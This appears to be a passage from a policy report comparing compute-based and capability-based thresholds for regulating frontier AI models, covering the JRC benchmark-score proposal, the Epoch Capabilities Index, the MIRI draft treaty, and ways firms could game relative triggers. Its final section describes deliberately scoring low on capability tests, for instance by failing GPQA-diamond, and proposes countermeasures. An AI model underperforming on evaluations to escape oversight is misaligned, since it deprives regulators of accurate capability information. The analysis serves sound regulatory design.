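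Better defenses could also justify releasing older models from the rule, but only if they arrive in time. With steady 4.5-fold annual growth, a model at the frontier falls below a threshold set one order of magnitude lower after about eighteen months. This takes nine months if the distance is half an order of magnitude, and a little over two years if it is one and a half. By choosing the distance, lawmakers are in effect guessing how long society needs to prepare for a new ability. Without a smoothing rule, the leap in the example would cut the time to prepare to about three months for a model released in January.

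## Measuring the frontier by capability: the JRC proposal for a reference model

All the rules in the previous section measure the frontier by the largest training run, but the model trained with the most compute is often not the most capable. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed the five-month-old GPT-4.5 on many tasks. It probably used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

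Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for the training that follows it. New methods for teaching models to reason then made the later training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training.

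The table shows how loosely compute and capability have matched since then. It uses estimates and scores from Epoch AI's data of June 2026.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8×10^26 FLOP | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 FLOP | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 FLOP | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7×10^24 FLOP | 149.7 |

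With Grok 4 as the largest run, the distance rule would cover GPT-4.5 and leave out DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores 12 points higher. (The estimate for GPT-4.5 also adds a fourth model to the three counted earlier as above 10^26 FLOP.)

Epoch AI expected the gap to be temporary. It reasoned that developers were increasing post-training compute so fast that it would soon rival pre-training compute, and that further progress would then require larger training runs again. Outsiders cannot check this prediction because the leading closed models of 2026 have no public compute estimates.

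A regulator could instead measure capability itself, which is what the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a method for this. The three wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), in the same collection as Erben and colleagues' study of compute. Their proposal does not bind the European Commission, and they leave open whether the Commission should use their method to classify models.

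### Turning test scores into one number

The regulator first picks a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Hobbhahn and colleagues want each benchmark to be widely accepted and publicly available, and to measure general abilities or add a skill that the others miss. Running it should cost less than about $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. They suggest six benchmarks and use four of them in their worked example:

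- MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test with ten options per question
- GPQA-diamond, a set of questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour each
- the hardest level of MATH, a test of mathematical reasoning
- HumanEval, a programming test

The other two, subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test whether a model can work through longer software and machine-learning tasks by itself.

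The next step combines each model's benchmark scores into one. The method first rescales the results so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores does not dominate. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so if each model is a point on a graph with one axis per benchmark, the points form a long, narrow cloud. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction is its general capability score.

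With benchmark scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, the example gives

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four benchmarks. The formula gives it 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights.

GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because the models' scores on it varied least, so a given difference in scores counts for more. After rescaling, each benchmark contributes about a quarter of the result. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore also offer a simpler version that averages the scores, and recommend it if the regulator wants a method most people can follow. In their data, the average puts the same models at or above GPT-4o as the formula does.

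### Setting the line at a reference model

The regulator then chooses a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o for illustration, which sets the threshold at 0.99. By July 2025 they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic choice. They leave the decision to the enforcement authority because it depends on law and policy as well as measurement.

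Of the 33 models in the example, nine are at or above GPT-4o. Six would qualify if Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the reference, and only two if it were o1-preview. Using GPT-4o also makes the classification sensitive to small measurement errors. Mistral Large, the next model down, is only 0.05 behind, and an extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it in the class. Such errors would matter much less with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference, because it leads the next model by 0.44.

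The capability line and the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold select different models. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B are above GPT-4o in capability, although Epoch AI estimates that both used less than 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1-405B and Mistral Large used more than 10^25 FLOP but are below GPT-4o in capability.

The example data contain obvious errors, and Hobbhahn and colleagues present them only as a proof of concept. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranks 31st of 33 because it kept reaching the limit on output length before giving an answer. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73 percent on MATH and GPT-4o at 48 percent, which is hard to believe.

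To find out how much such errors matter, Hobbhahn and colleagues perturbed the data and compared the new rankings with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors of about 2.5 percentage points in every score | 0.97 |
| Random errors of about 5 percentage points | 0.91 |
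| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 on average |

A tau of 0.91 means that about 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models changed order. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, which seems right for ranking models. In a law, however, only changes that move a model across the threshold affect anyone's duties, and the tests do not measure those. Errors of 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark would typically move a model's total by 0.13, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

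### What a general score leaves out

The score uses only the main direction of the cloud, which accounts for 69 percent of the variation between models. A model can therefore be strong in one field and still rank low. In the example, Gemini 1.0 Pro scores 50 percent on GPQA-diamond and GPT-4o scores 44 percent, but Gemini's total is far below the line.

A model that is mediocre overall may also be dangerous in one respect. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, notes that general scores don't directly measure whether a model would help with a cyberattack or a weapon. He proposes adding tests for specific harms, with the expensive ones applied only to models that exceed a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. This saves money but could still miss a weaker general model with one dangerous skill.

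Some risks depend on how many people use a model. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose counting the people who interact directly with a model. A biased model with a very large audience could then qualify as a systemic risk no matter how far it was behind the frontier.

### Sparing weaker models most of the tests

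Under the JRC proposal, a developer can stop testing as soon as a model is clearly too weak. The percentages below are illustrative.

| Step | Test | Result that ends the process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MMLU-Pro | below 65 percent |
| 2 | GPQA-diamond and MATH | below 40 and 45 percent |
| 3 | Remaining benchmarks and total score | total below the reference model |

In the example data, testing would stop after the first step for 19 of the 33 models. It would stop after the second for another three if failing either test were enough to end it, which the proposal does not make clear. The remaining 11 include all nine models at or above GPT-4o, so the shortcut would not have missed any. It works this well because the cutoffs are just below GPT-4o's scores. The regulator would have to raise them whenever it chose a stronger reference model.

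Running the full procedure takes up to 18 days of staff time and costs at most $6,000, or $1,000 for each of the six benchmarks. This is a small burden even for a start-up, compared with the millions of dollars that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs.

The drawback is that a capability score exists only after training. A regulator that wanted developers to announce or secure a training run would still need a compute figure. The score would be more useful for deciding which announced models should trigger the expensive duties.

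### Saturated benchmarks

A perfect result on all four benchmarks gives a score of only 4.90. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 3.11 in early 2025, more than halfway from GPT-4o's score to the maximum. It scored 95 percent on MATH and 97 percent on HumanEval, so later models could gain very little on either. About 90 percent of the remaining room for improvement was on GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro. By September 2026, the best released model was 21 points above o3-mini on Epoch AI's index. At least two of the four benchmarks can therefore no longer separate the leading models.

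Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum, and would then replace it. Applying the rule takes some judgment, because many benchmarks have errors in their answer keys. If 3 percent of the key is wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores about 97 percent, so the benchmark never counts as saturated unless the regulator lowers the official maximum, which the proposal allows.

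Replacement benchmarks may not last long either, since Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100 percent on the security benchmark ExploitBench. A regulator would need to keep finding harder tests, and each change would make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

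Openness also conflicts with reliability. Developers can assess themselves only if the questions are public, but public questions can end up in training data, and then a model may have memorized the answers. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the authority could keep some tests hidden as a check.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as an alternative

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around saturation by linking easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* describes it as a composite of more than 42 benchmarks. For each benchmark, a curve relates a model's capability to its expected score. In simple form,

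expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a determines how steep the curve is. Suppose a is 0.2. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 130, models with capabilities of 150 and 160 score 98.2 and 99.8 percent, which is almost a tie. On a hard one with a difficulty of 160, they score 12 and 50 percent. The index estimates capability and difficulty together from all available results. A new model doesn't have to take the old tests, as long as other models connect the old tests to the new ones.

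The scale has no maximum. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4o scores 128.8, and GPT-6 Astra scores 167, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on that model. The JRC formula would fit every score above GPT-4o's into a range of less than four units, and o3-mini and its successors already cover most of that range.

The two methods largely agree on older models. All nine models that the JRC formula places at or above GPT-4o are also at or above it in Epoch AI's index. The index also places two other models from the JRC's list above GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B by less than 0.2 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 11 points. DeepSeek-R1's result confirms that its low JRC score was a testing error.

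The index therefore lets us apply the idea of a reference model to 2026. The table shows how many of the 230 models in Epoch AI's data of 1 September are at or above each reference, and how many developers made them. The data predate GPT-6 Astra.

| Reference model | Index score | Models covered | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | 133 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | 88 | 13 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 85 | 12 |
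| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 41 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6 | 2 |

The count includes models that developers have since withdrawn and treats variants such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro as separate models. It leaves out any model with results on fewer than four benchmarks.

The choice of reference model affects coverage far more than the statistics behind the score do. With GPT-5 as the reference, the rule would cover 41 models from ten developers, within the range of 5 to 15 companies that the chairs of the EU's safety chapter had in mind. Switching to GPT-5.5, released less than nine months later, would remove 35 of those models and leave only OpenAI and Anthropic covered.

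The index was not built for legal use, and Epoch AI warns that a model's score can shift even when its own results have not changed, because all scores are recalculated together. Gemini 3 Pro has scored 154.0, 153.4 and 153.1 in different editions. Shifts this small can change a model's legal status. In the June 2026 edition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of May 2025 was 0.1 points below o1. By September it was 0.4 points above, so with o1 as the reference it would have entered the class without having changed. A regulator could prevent this by using one fixed edition until the next official update.

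Indices from different organizations or different days can also disagree. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and put GPT-6 Astra four points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days later, it reported a tie for first place and a six-point gap between Astra and Sol. If a law had covered all models within five points of Astra, it would have covered Sol on the first date but not the second.

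### Updating the reference every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the regulator review the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. At each review, the threshold should be set between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest model outside that group. As the threshold rises, models that fall below it lose their "most advanced" status. But someone still has to decide which models belong to the group, and the scores help only when there is a clear gap between one model and the next.

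The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since February 2024. The median model held the lead for about seven weeks, so the leader would typically change three or four times in the six months between reviews.

How far the threshold falls behind the frontier between reviews matters more than which model leads. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or seven points in six months. A threshold set five points below the leader would therefore be about 12 points below it by the next review. In the September data, 8 models are within five points of the leader and 38 are within 12, so the number of covered models could grow almost fivefold between reviews and then drop suddenly when the threshold is reset. Raising the threshold by about one point a month between reviews would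 avoid most of this fluctuation, but it would rely on a forecast, as the chip caps in the AI Diffusion Rule did.

### One model, two scores

Even on a single benchmark, a model's score depends on how the tester runs it. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that presents the test to a model and carries out its actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. OpenAI's announcement gives the higher figure.

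The standard harness treats all developers' models alike, so its result is better for ranking them, and a law that compares models with a reference needs this kind of result. The other result is closer to what a customer can achieve with the tools OpenAI provides, so it may be a better guide to the harm someone could do with the model. A law that depends on whether a model is dangerous needs this second kind.

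Hobbhahn and colleagues prioritize comparability between models, so they fix how the tester asks each question, the model's settings and the number of runs to average. For longer tasks, they would give every model the same basic tools for running commands and editing code. They don't try to get the best possible performance from each model, because the method only has to show differences between models.

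This works only if a common set-up holds all models back about equally, and DeepSeek-R1's failure to finish its answers shows that it may not. A regulator could let developers challenge a set-up that lowers their model's score, but a developer that wants to avoid the duties has no reason to complain about a low score. The regulator would therefore have to rerun some tests itself, even if no developer made its model underperform on purpose.

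### Models that nobody outside has tested

A public index also lags the true frontier, because most of its data come from released models. For example, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from public release, is missing from Epoch AI's September data.

Leaving internal models out of the index can make a moving threshold much too low. Suppose a law covers every model within ten points of the best one. Claude Fable 5 leads the September data with a score of 162.5, so the threshold is 152.5 and the law covers 31 models. If a company has an internal model six months ahead of the best released one, that model would score about 169.5 at the current pace of progress. The threshold should then be 159.5, which would cover only four of the released models. With the lower threshold, the law would impose duties on developers it was intended to exempt.

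It also misses the internal model, which may be the riskiest. If the law required developers to report internal models, it could also require their scores on the same benchmarks, which would cost only a few thousand dollars to run.

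## Proposals in which the compute limit falls as algorithms improve

The moving thresholds described so far rise as the frontier advances. Some proposed international agreements would instead lower the limit over time, to keep everyone below a given capability that takes less compute to reach each year.

The main example is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

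### The limits and who can change them

| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban on that training |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Less than 10^22 FLOP | No duties |

Before starting a training run in the middle band, a country must submit all training code, all training data and an estimate of the compute. The coalition's technical body can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. It can also authorize exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

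The draft's upper limit is a tenth of the EU's figure. The draft bans training above that limit, while the EU only adds duties above its own. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times as much compute as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly as a buffer against better algorithms. They would prefer to limit capability directly, but they say nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

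Other proposals set very different limits. *Taking control* (2023) recommended an "initial" ban above 10^24 FLOP and noted that new algorithms make systems more powerful at a given level of compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two proposals to reserve training for an international institution, one above 10^23 FLOP and the other above 10^24. Of the four proposals with a strict limit in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the MIRI draft has the lowest, and two others allow up to 10^27, a thousand times as much. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it would take a little over six years to fall by a factor of a thousand.

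The MIRI draft has no formula for lowering its limits. The technical body proposes changes, and each member of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's director-general can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

The evidence would come from testing models that developers train within the limits. Officials could compare models trained with 10^23 FLOP from one year to the next and see directly how much more capability the same compute produces. They would learn less about runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has to report.

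Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the limits from pressure to relax them. But the requirement also lets either country block a reduction. If one does, an emergency cut ends after 30 days and the previous limit returns. The procedure therefore favors keeping the limit where it is, although the reasoning behind the agreement suggests the limit may have to keep falling.

### Why a fixed line becomes laxer

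Suppose that a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and that in some year this takes 10^25 FLOP of training. The table applies the earlier formula for the compute needed to match an older model over three years, at three rates of algorithmic progress. The last column is for a threshold that also starts at 10^25 FLOP but rises 4.5-fold a year, in line with the largest training run, and reaches 9.1×10^26 FLOP after three years.

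| Yearly fall in compute required | Compute that is now enough | Fixed line is too high by a factor of | Indexed line is too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.7×10^23 FLOP | 27 | about 2,500 |
| Sixfold | 4.6×10^22 FLOP | 216 | about 20,000 |
| Twentyfold | 1.3×10^21 FLOP | 8,000 | about 730,000 |

With a threefold fall and a fixed threshold, a developer could train the dangerous model with anything from 3.7×10^23 to 10^25 FLOP and have no duties. A frontier-indexed threshold exempts even larger runs. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act allows for this problem in principle by mentioning algorithmic improvements as grounds for amending the Act's threshold.

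This reasoning holds only if danger begins at a fixed level of ability and the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling quickly. Researchers have tried to measure how fast it falls.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

The threefold rate in the MIRI draft comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which covers only pre-training, up to 2023. Some other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold a year, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

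Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to put models on a single scale, and then separated the effect of compute from that of better methods:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 by comparing larger and smaller models trained with the same recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute developers needed to reach the same capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

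The range around this figure is wide, from 1 to 50, mainly because k depends on just twelve of Meta's Llama models. Two of the three Llama families imply a four- or fivefold fall, and the third implies a twentyfold fall. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the estimate rose to about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives higher figures because it measures how fast others can reduce the compute needed to match an existing model. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, the author found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median fall in compute was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following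 year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

As a check, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed fell roughly 40-fold a year. But the results for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. A commenter pointed out that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute because they use more when they answer. The commenter still considered threefold too low for catch-up, and expected the compute needed to fall about 13-fold over the next year on the post's measure.

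A limit meant to stop anyone from reproducing a known dangerous ability should fall at the catch-up rate, because later developers can train on the outputs of earlier models. Ho and colleagues exclude such distilled models from their main estimate, so their sixfold figure may be too low for this purpose.

However, none of these rates is reliable enough to write into law. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2 to 200 per year, the MIRI author's interval, the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP after one year could be between 5×10^21 and 5×10^23 FLOP. This uncertainty is a good reason for the draft to rely on tests and official decisions.

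### Lower limits are harder to enforce

A falling limit reaches developers who were never near the frontier. Under the price assumptions used earlier, a limit that started at 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and fell to track the same capability would cover training runs costing about $94,000 in 2027 if the compute required fell threefold a year, and about $12,000 if it fell sixfold. Many university laboratories and small companies could afford a run at either price.

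These runs also need fewer chips. The MIRI draft requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After three annual threefold reductions, the limit would be 3.7×10^22 FLOP, and the same cluster would reach it in 27 days. To restore the two-year delay, the coalition would have to lower the cluster threshold to 0.6 of an H100, which is less than a single chip.

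Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If algorithmic progress continued for long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those machines.

The draft therefore tries to slow the progress itself by restricting research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and the coalition can ban such research entirely. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary, partly because progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold, as much as two years of average progress would.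 After a jump like that, the limit could be far too high before officials noticed.

If the restrictions worked, the limit could stay near 10^24 FLOP. But verifying them would require monitoring people as well as chips, through interviews, employment records and auditors inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, which seems few enough to monitor, but millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If better data explains most of the progress, as Epoch AI suggests it might, the restrictions would also have to cover work on training data.

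### Leaders reach new capabilities first

Critics of a falling limit can reply that better algorithms also help the leading developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given capability, from a performance effect, which gives each developer more capability for the same compute.

The formula from Ho and colleagues shows how leaders can stay ahead. If two developers use the same methods, b is the same for both, and the difference in capability is

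k × ln(F1/F2)

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute is then 0.77 units behind, no matter how much the methods improve. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals about 17 months of progress. A government that tests the leader's models could use that time to find a new danger before smaller developers can reproduce it.

This supports strict duties at the frontier, but it is a weaker argument for exempting followers, who reach the same capability later. Followers may also get there sooner than the formula suggests, because they can learn from the leader's model. The recent lag of open-weight models is four months, much shorter than 17 months.

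### Absolute and relative danger

How much the followers matter depends on whether the risk is absolute or relative, a distinction Kumar and Manning draw. Scher and colleagues argue that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favor attackers so heavily that defense is infeasible. They expect a dangerous period even where defense eventually wins, because AI will probably be able to attack critical computer systems before anyone has used it to secure them all. They consider superintelligence an absolute danger, since a single developer anywhere could threaten everyone.

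For most other dangers, the right limit can change as defenses improve. It should fall in proportion to gains in algorithmic efficiency if society's ability to cope stays the same, but should be indexed to the frontier if that ability improves as fast as the leading models do. Defenses against cyberattacks might keep up while defenses against biological weapons do not, and a single compute limit cannot account for both.

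An index also gives society less time than it seems to. If the line is one order of magnitude below the largest run, a frontier model stays covered for about eighteen months. But a new model with the same abilities needs less compute, so it falls below the line sooner. If the compute required falls threefold a year, a developer could train such a model below the line after about eleven months. At sixfold it would take about eight months, and at twentyfold about six.

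### What adaptation has to achieve

Older capabilities may become safe enough to exempt if society has adapted to them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a repeating cycle of assessing risks, identifying possible responses, putting suitable ones in place, and measuring how well they work. It defines resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle. According to the paper, adapting to advanced AI is especially hard because the technology changes quickly, its effects could be very large, and some harms are indirect.

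To justify an exemption, the government would need evidence that defenses against a particular dangerous ability are in place and work, not just a plan for adapting. For software flaws, this means evidence that users have installed the fixes, because publishing a fix does not protect those who haven't. For biological weapons, it might mean evidence that companies that make DNA to order screen their customers, and that testers posing as customers have failed to get dangerous orders through. A larger training run elsewhere provides no such evidence, so a rule that exempts older models whenever the frontier advances may exempt them too early. A fixed capability floor could keep them covered until the evidence exists.

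The evidence has to come before the exemption because an exemption may be impossible to undo. Once a model is exempt, its developer might publish the weights without testing for dangerous abilities. The government could not recall the copies if the defenses turned out to be inadequate.

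## Gaming a relative trigger, and the problem of fast followers

When a law exempts models that have fallen behind the frontier, companies can gain from being behind or seeming to be. Some ways of avoiding the law's duties work against any threshold, but others work only when the threshold depends on what rivals do.

### Evasion that any line invites

The easiest way to avoid a compute threshold is to stop just below it. A developer that planned a run of 1.1×10^26 FLOP could train with 9.5×10^25 instead. According to the formula from Ho and colleagues, the developer would lose about two weeks of progress at the frontier.

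Companies can also split the work. If one trains a base model with 9×10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds another 9×10^25, the resulting model took 1.8×10^26 operations to train. On the most natural reading of California's SB 53, neither company is a frontier developer.

A developer can also move compute from training to inference (running the finished model). Caputo (2025) warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU's 10^25 figure may miss what makes reasoning models capable unless regulators interpret the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute quite broadly. Companies have good commercial reasons to use more inference, so a regulator could rarely show that a company did so to avoid the law.

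Under a fixed threshold, a developer that stays just below the line falls further behind the leader every year. If it stays at 9×10^25 FLOP while the leader goes from 10^27 to 10^28, and their methods are equally good, its lag grows from about nine months to about 17, by a rough estimate. If the threshold is always a tenth of the largest run, the developer can stay just below it permanently, growing as fast as the leader, remaining about nine months behind and never having any duties.

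### Two firms under a one-order-of-magnitude rule

The table shows a leader and a follower over two generations of models. The law covers every model within one order of magnitude of the largest run.

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's run | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
| Relative line | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Follower's run | 9×10^25 FLOP | 9×10^26 FLOP |
| Follower under the relative line | exempt | exempt |
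| Follower under a fixed line of 10^26 | exempt | covered |

The follower's second model used ten times as much compute as its first. It is exempt from the law only because the leader trained a larger model before the follower released it.

The follower's second model is probably also more capable than the leader's first. If compute for the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, the two generations are about eighteen months apart. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls threefold a year, 9×10^26 FLOP achieves as much as 4.8×10^27 FLOP would have with the old methods. The follower can therefore release a better model without the testing, security and reporting that were required for the leader's first.

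The leader's tests don't assess the follower's safeguards. A defender of the rule can reply that those tests have already shown everyone what such a model can do, such as help with cyberattacks, but they can't show whether the follower's model refuses such requests or whether thieves could copy its weights.

The exemption also helps followers catch up. Suppose the duties delay each of the leader's releases by two months. A follower that was four months behind, the recent average for open-weight models, is then only two months behind. The leader's earlier work also makes the follower's product cheaper to develop, so the leader bears the regulatory burden of a capability that both companies profit from.

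This gap between leader and follower depends on the frontier continuing to move. Caputo expected that if returns from larger pre-training runs diminished, many more companies would catch up, partly because advanced chips would become easier to buy. The relative threshold would then stop rising, and followers would cross it. The rule therefore exempts the most followers when the frontier is moving fastest, which is also when regulators know least about the new models.

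### A rule that covers only record-setters

A rule that covers only record-setting models, as the White House commitments of July 2023 did on one reading, burdens only the first mover. In the example, a rival that finished its own run of 10^28 FLOP a week after the leader would be exempt if its model was no better than the leader's. The distance rule would still cover that rival, because it exempts only models trained with less than a tenth of the leader's compute.

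The order of release can then determine who has duties. Suppose the best model on the market scores 100, and two companies have finished models that score 108 and 110. The rule covers both models if the weaker one comes out first, but only the stronger one if the order is reversed. The company with the weaker model gains by waiting if complying with the duties would cost more than the sales it loses in the meantime.

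### Waiting for the line to rise

A company can also benefit from waiting under a distance rule, but mostly if its model is just above the line. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, a model 20 percent above the line becomes exempt after about six weeks, while one three times above it takes nearly nine months. The median leading model on Epoch AI's index keeps its lead for about seven weeks, so a company near the top that waited nine months would be selling an outdated model. A company selling a cheaper, smaller model might not mind a six-week delay.

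If the regulator updates the threshold every quarter, a company can avoid duties by delaying a finished model's release by one day, from 31 March to 1 April. The six-monthly reviews that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would create fewer such dates, but the threshold would change more at each one. A law could instead apply the threshold in force on the day training began. This would remove the reason to hold back a finished model, but a developer could still gain by starting its training run a few days later.

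### Moving the line on purpose

Under a fixed threshold, a false compute figure changes only the duties of the company that reports it, but under a relative threshold, a false figure from the leader also changes other companies' duties. The table shows what happens if the leader in the example misreports its second run.

| What the leader reports | Line | Follower's model of 9×10^26 | Leader's smaller model of 2×10^27 |
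|---|---|---|---|
| The true figure, 10^28 | 10^27 | exempt | covered |
| Too little, 10^27 | 10^26 | covered | covered |
| Too much, 3×10^28 | 3×10^27 | exempt | exempt |

A leader that hides the size of its run puts duties on a rival and loses nothing, because its own largest model has duties in any case. Overstating the run frees the leader's cheaper products from duties, but also frees those of its rivals. Training a larger model just to raise the threshold would make no sense, because on the price assumptions used earlier, 10^28 FLOP costs about $3.6 billion in 2026, far more than anyone would pay to escape testing.

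When a floor is tied to the best open-weight model, as in the AI Diffusion Rule, a company can exempt its closed models by publishing the weights of a better one. Doing this for its flagship is unattractive, because few customers would pay for the closed model once a better one was openly available. The company could still exempt its weaker closed products this way, and a company that earns its money elsewhere might not mind giving a model away. Such cases may be rare, but published weights cannot be withdrawn, whereas a false compute figure can be corrected.

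### Scoring badly on purpose

If the law measures capability, a developer can also try to get low scores on the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. In strategic underperformance, the developer makes the model itself worse, either in general or on the benchmark that lowers the total score most. In strategic under-elicitation, the developer leaves the model's abilities intact but runs the tests in a way that doesn't bring them out.

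With the example weights, a developer trying to avoid the trigger would benefit most from deliberately doing badly on GPQA-diamond. Losing ten percentage points there lowers the total score by 0.33, while the same reduction would require losing 17 points on HumanEval. The stepwise procedure makes evasion even easier, because a developer could avoid the trigger by failing the first test, MMLU-Pro, however well the model would have done on the others.

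Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several countermeasures:

- Developers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could reveal violations.
- The regulator specifies exactly how to run each benchmark.
- The regulator can use hidden questions. A model that its developer had trained to fail the public ones would probably do better on these.
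- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer claims to have used, the regulator's result counts.

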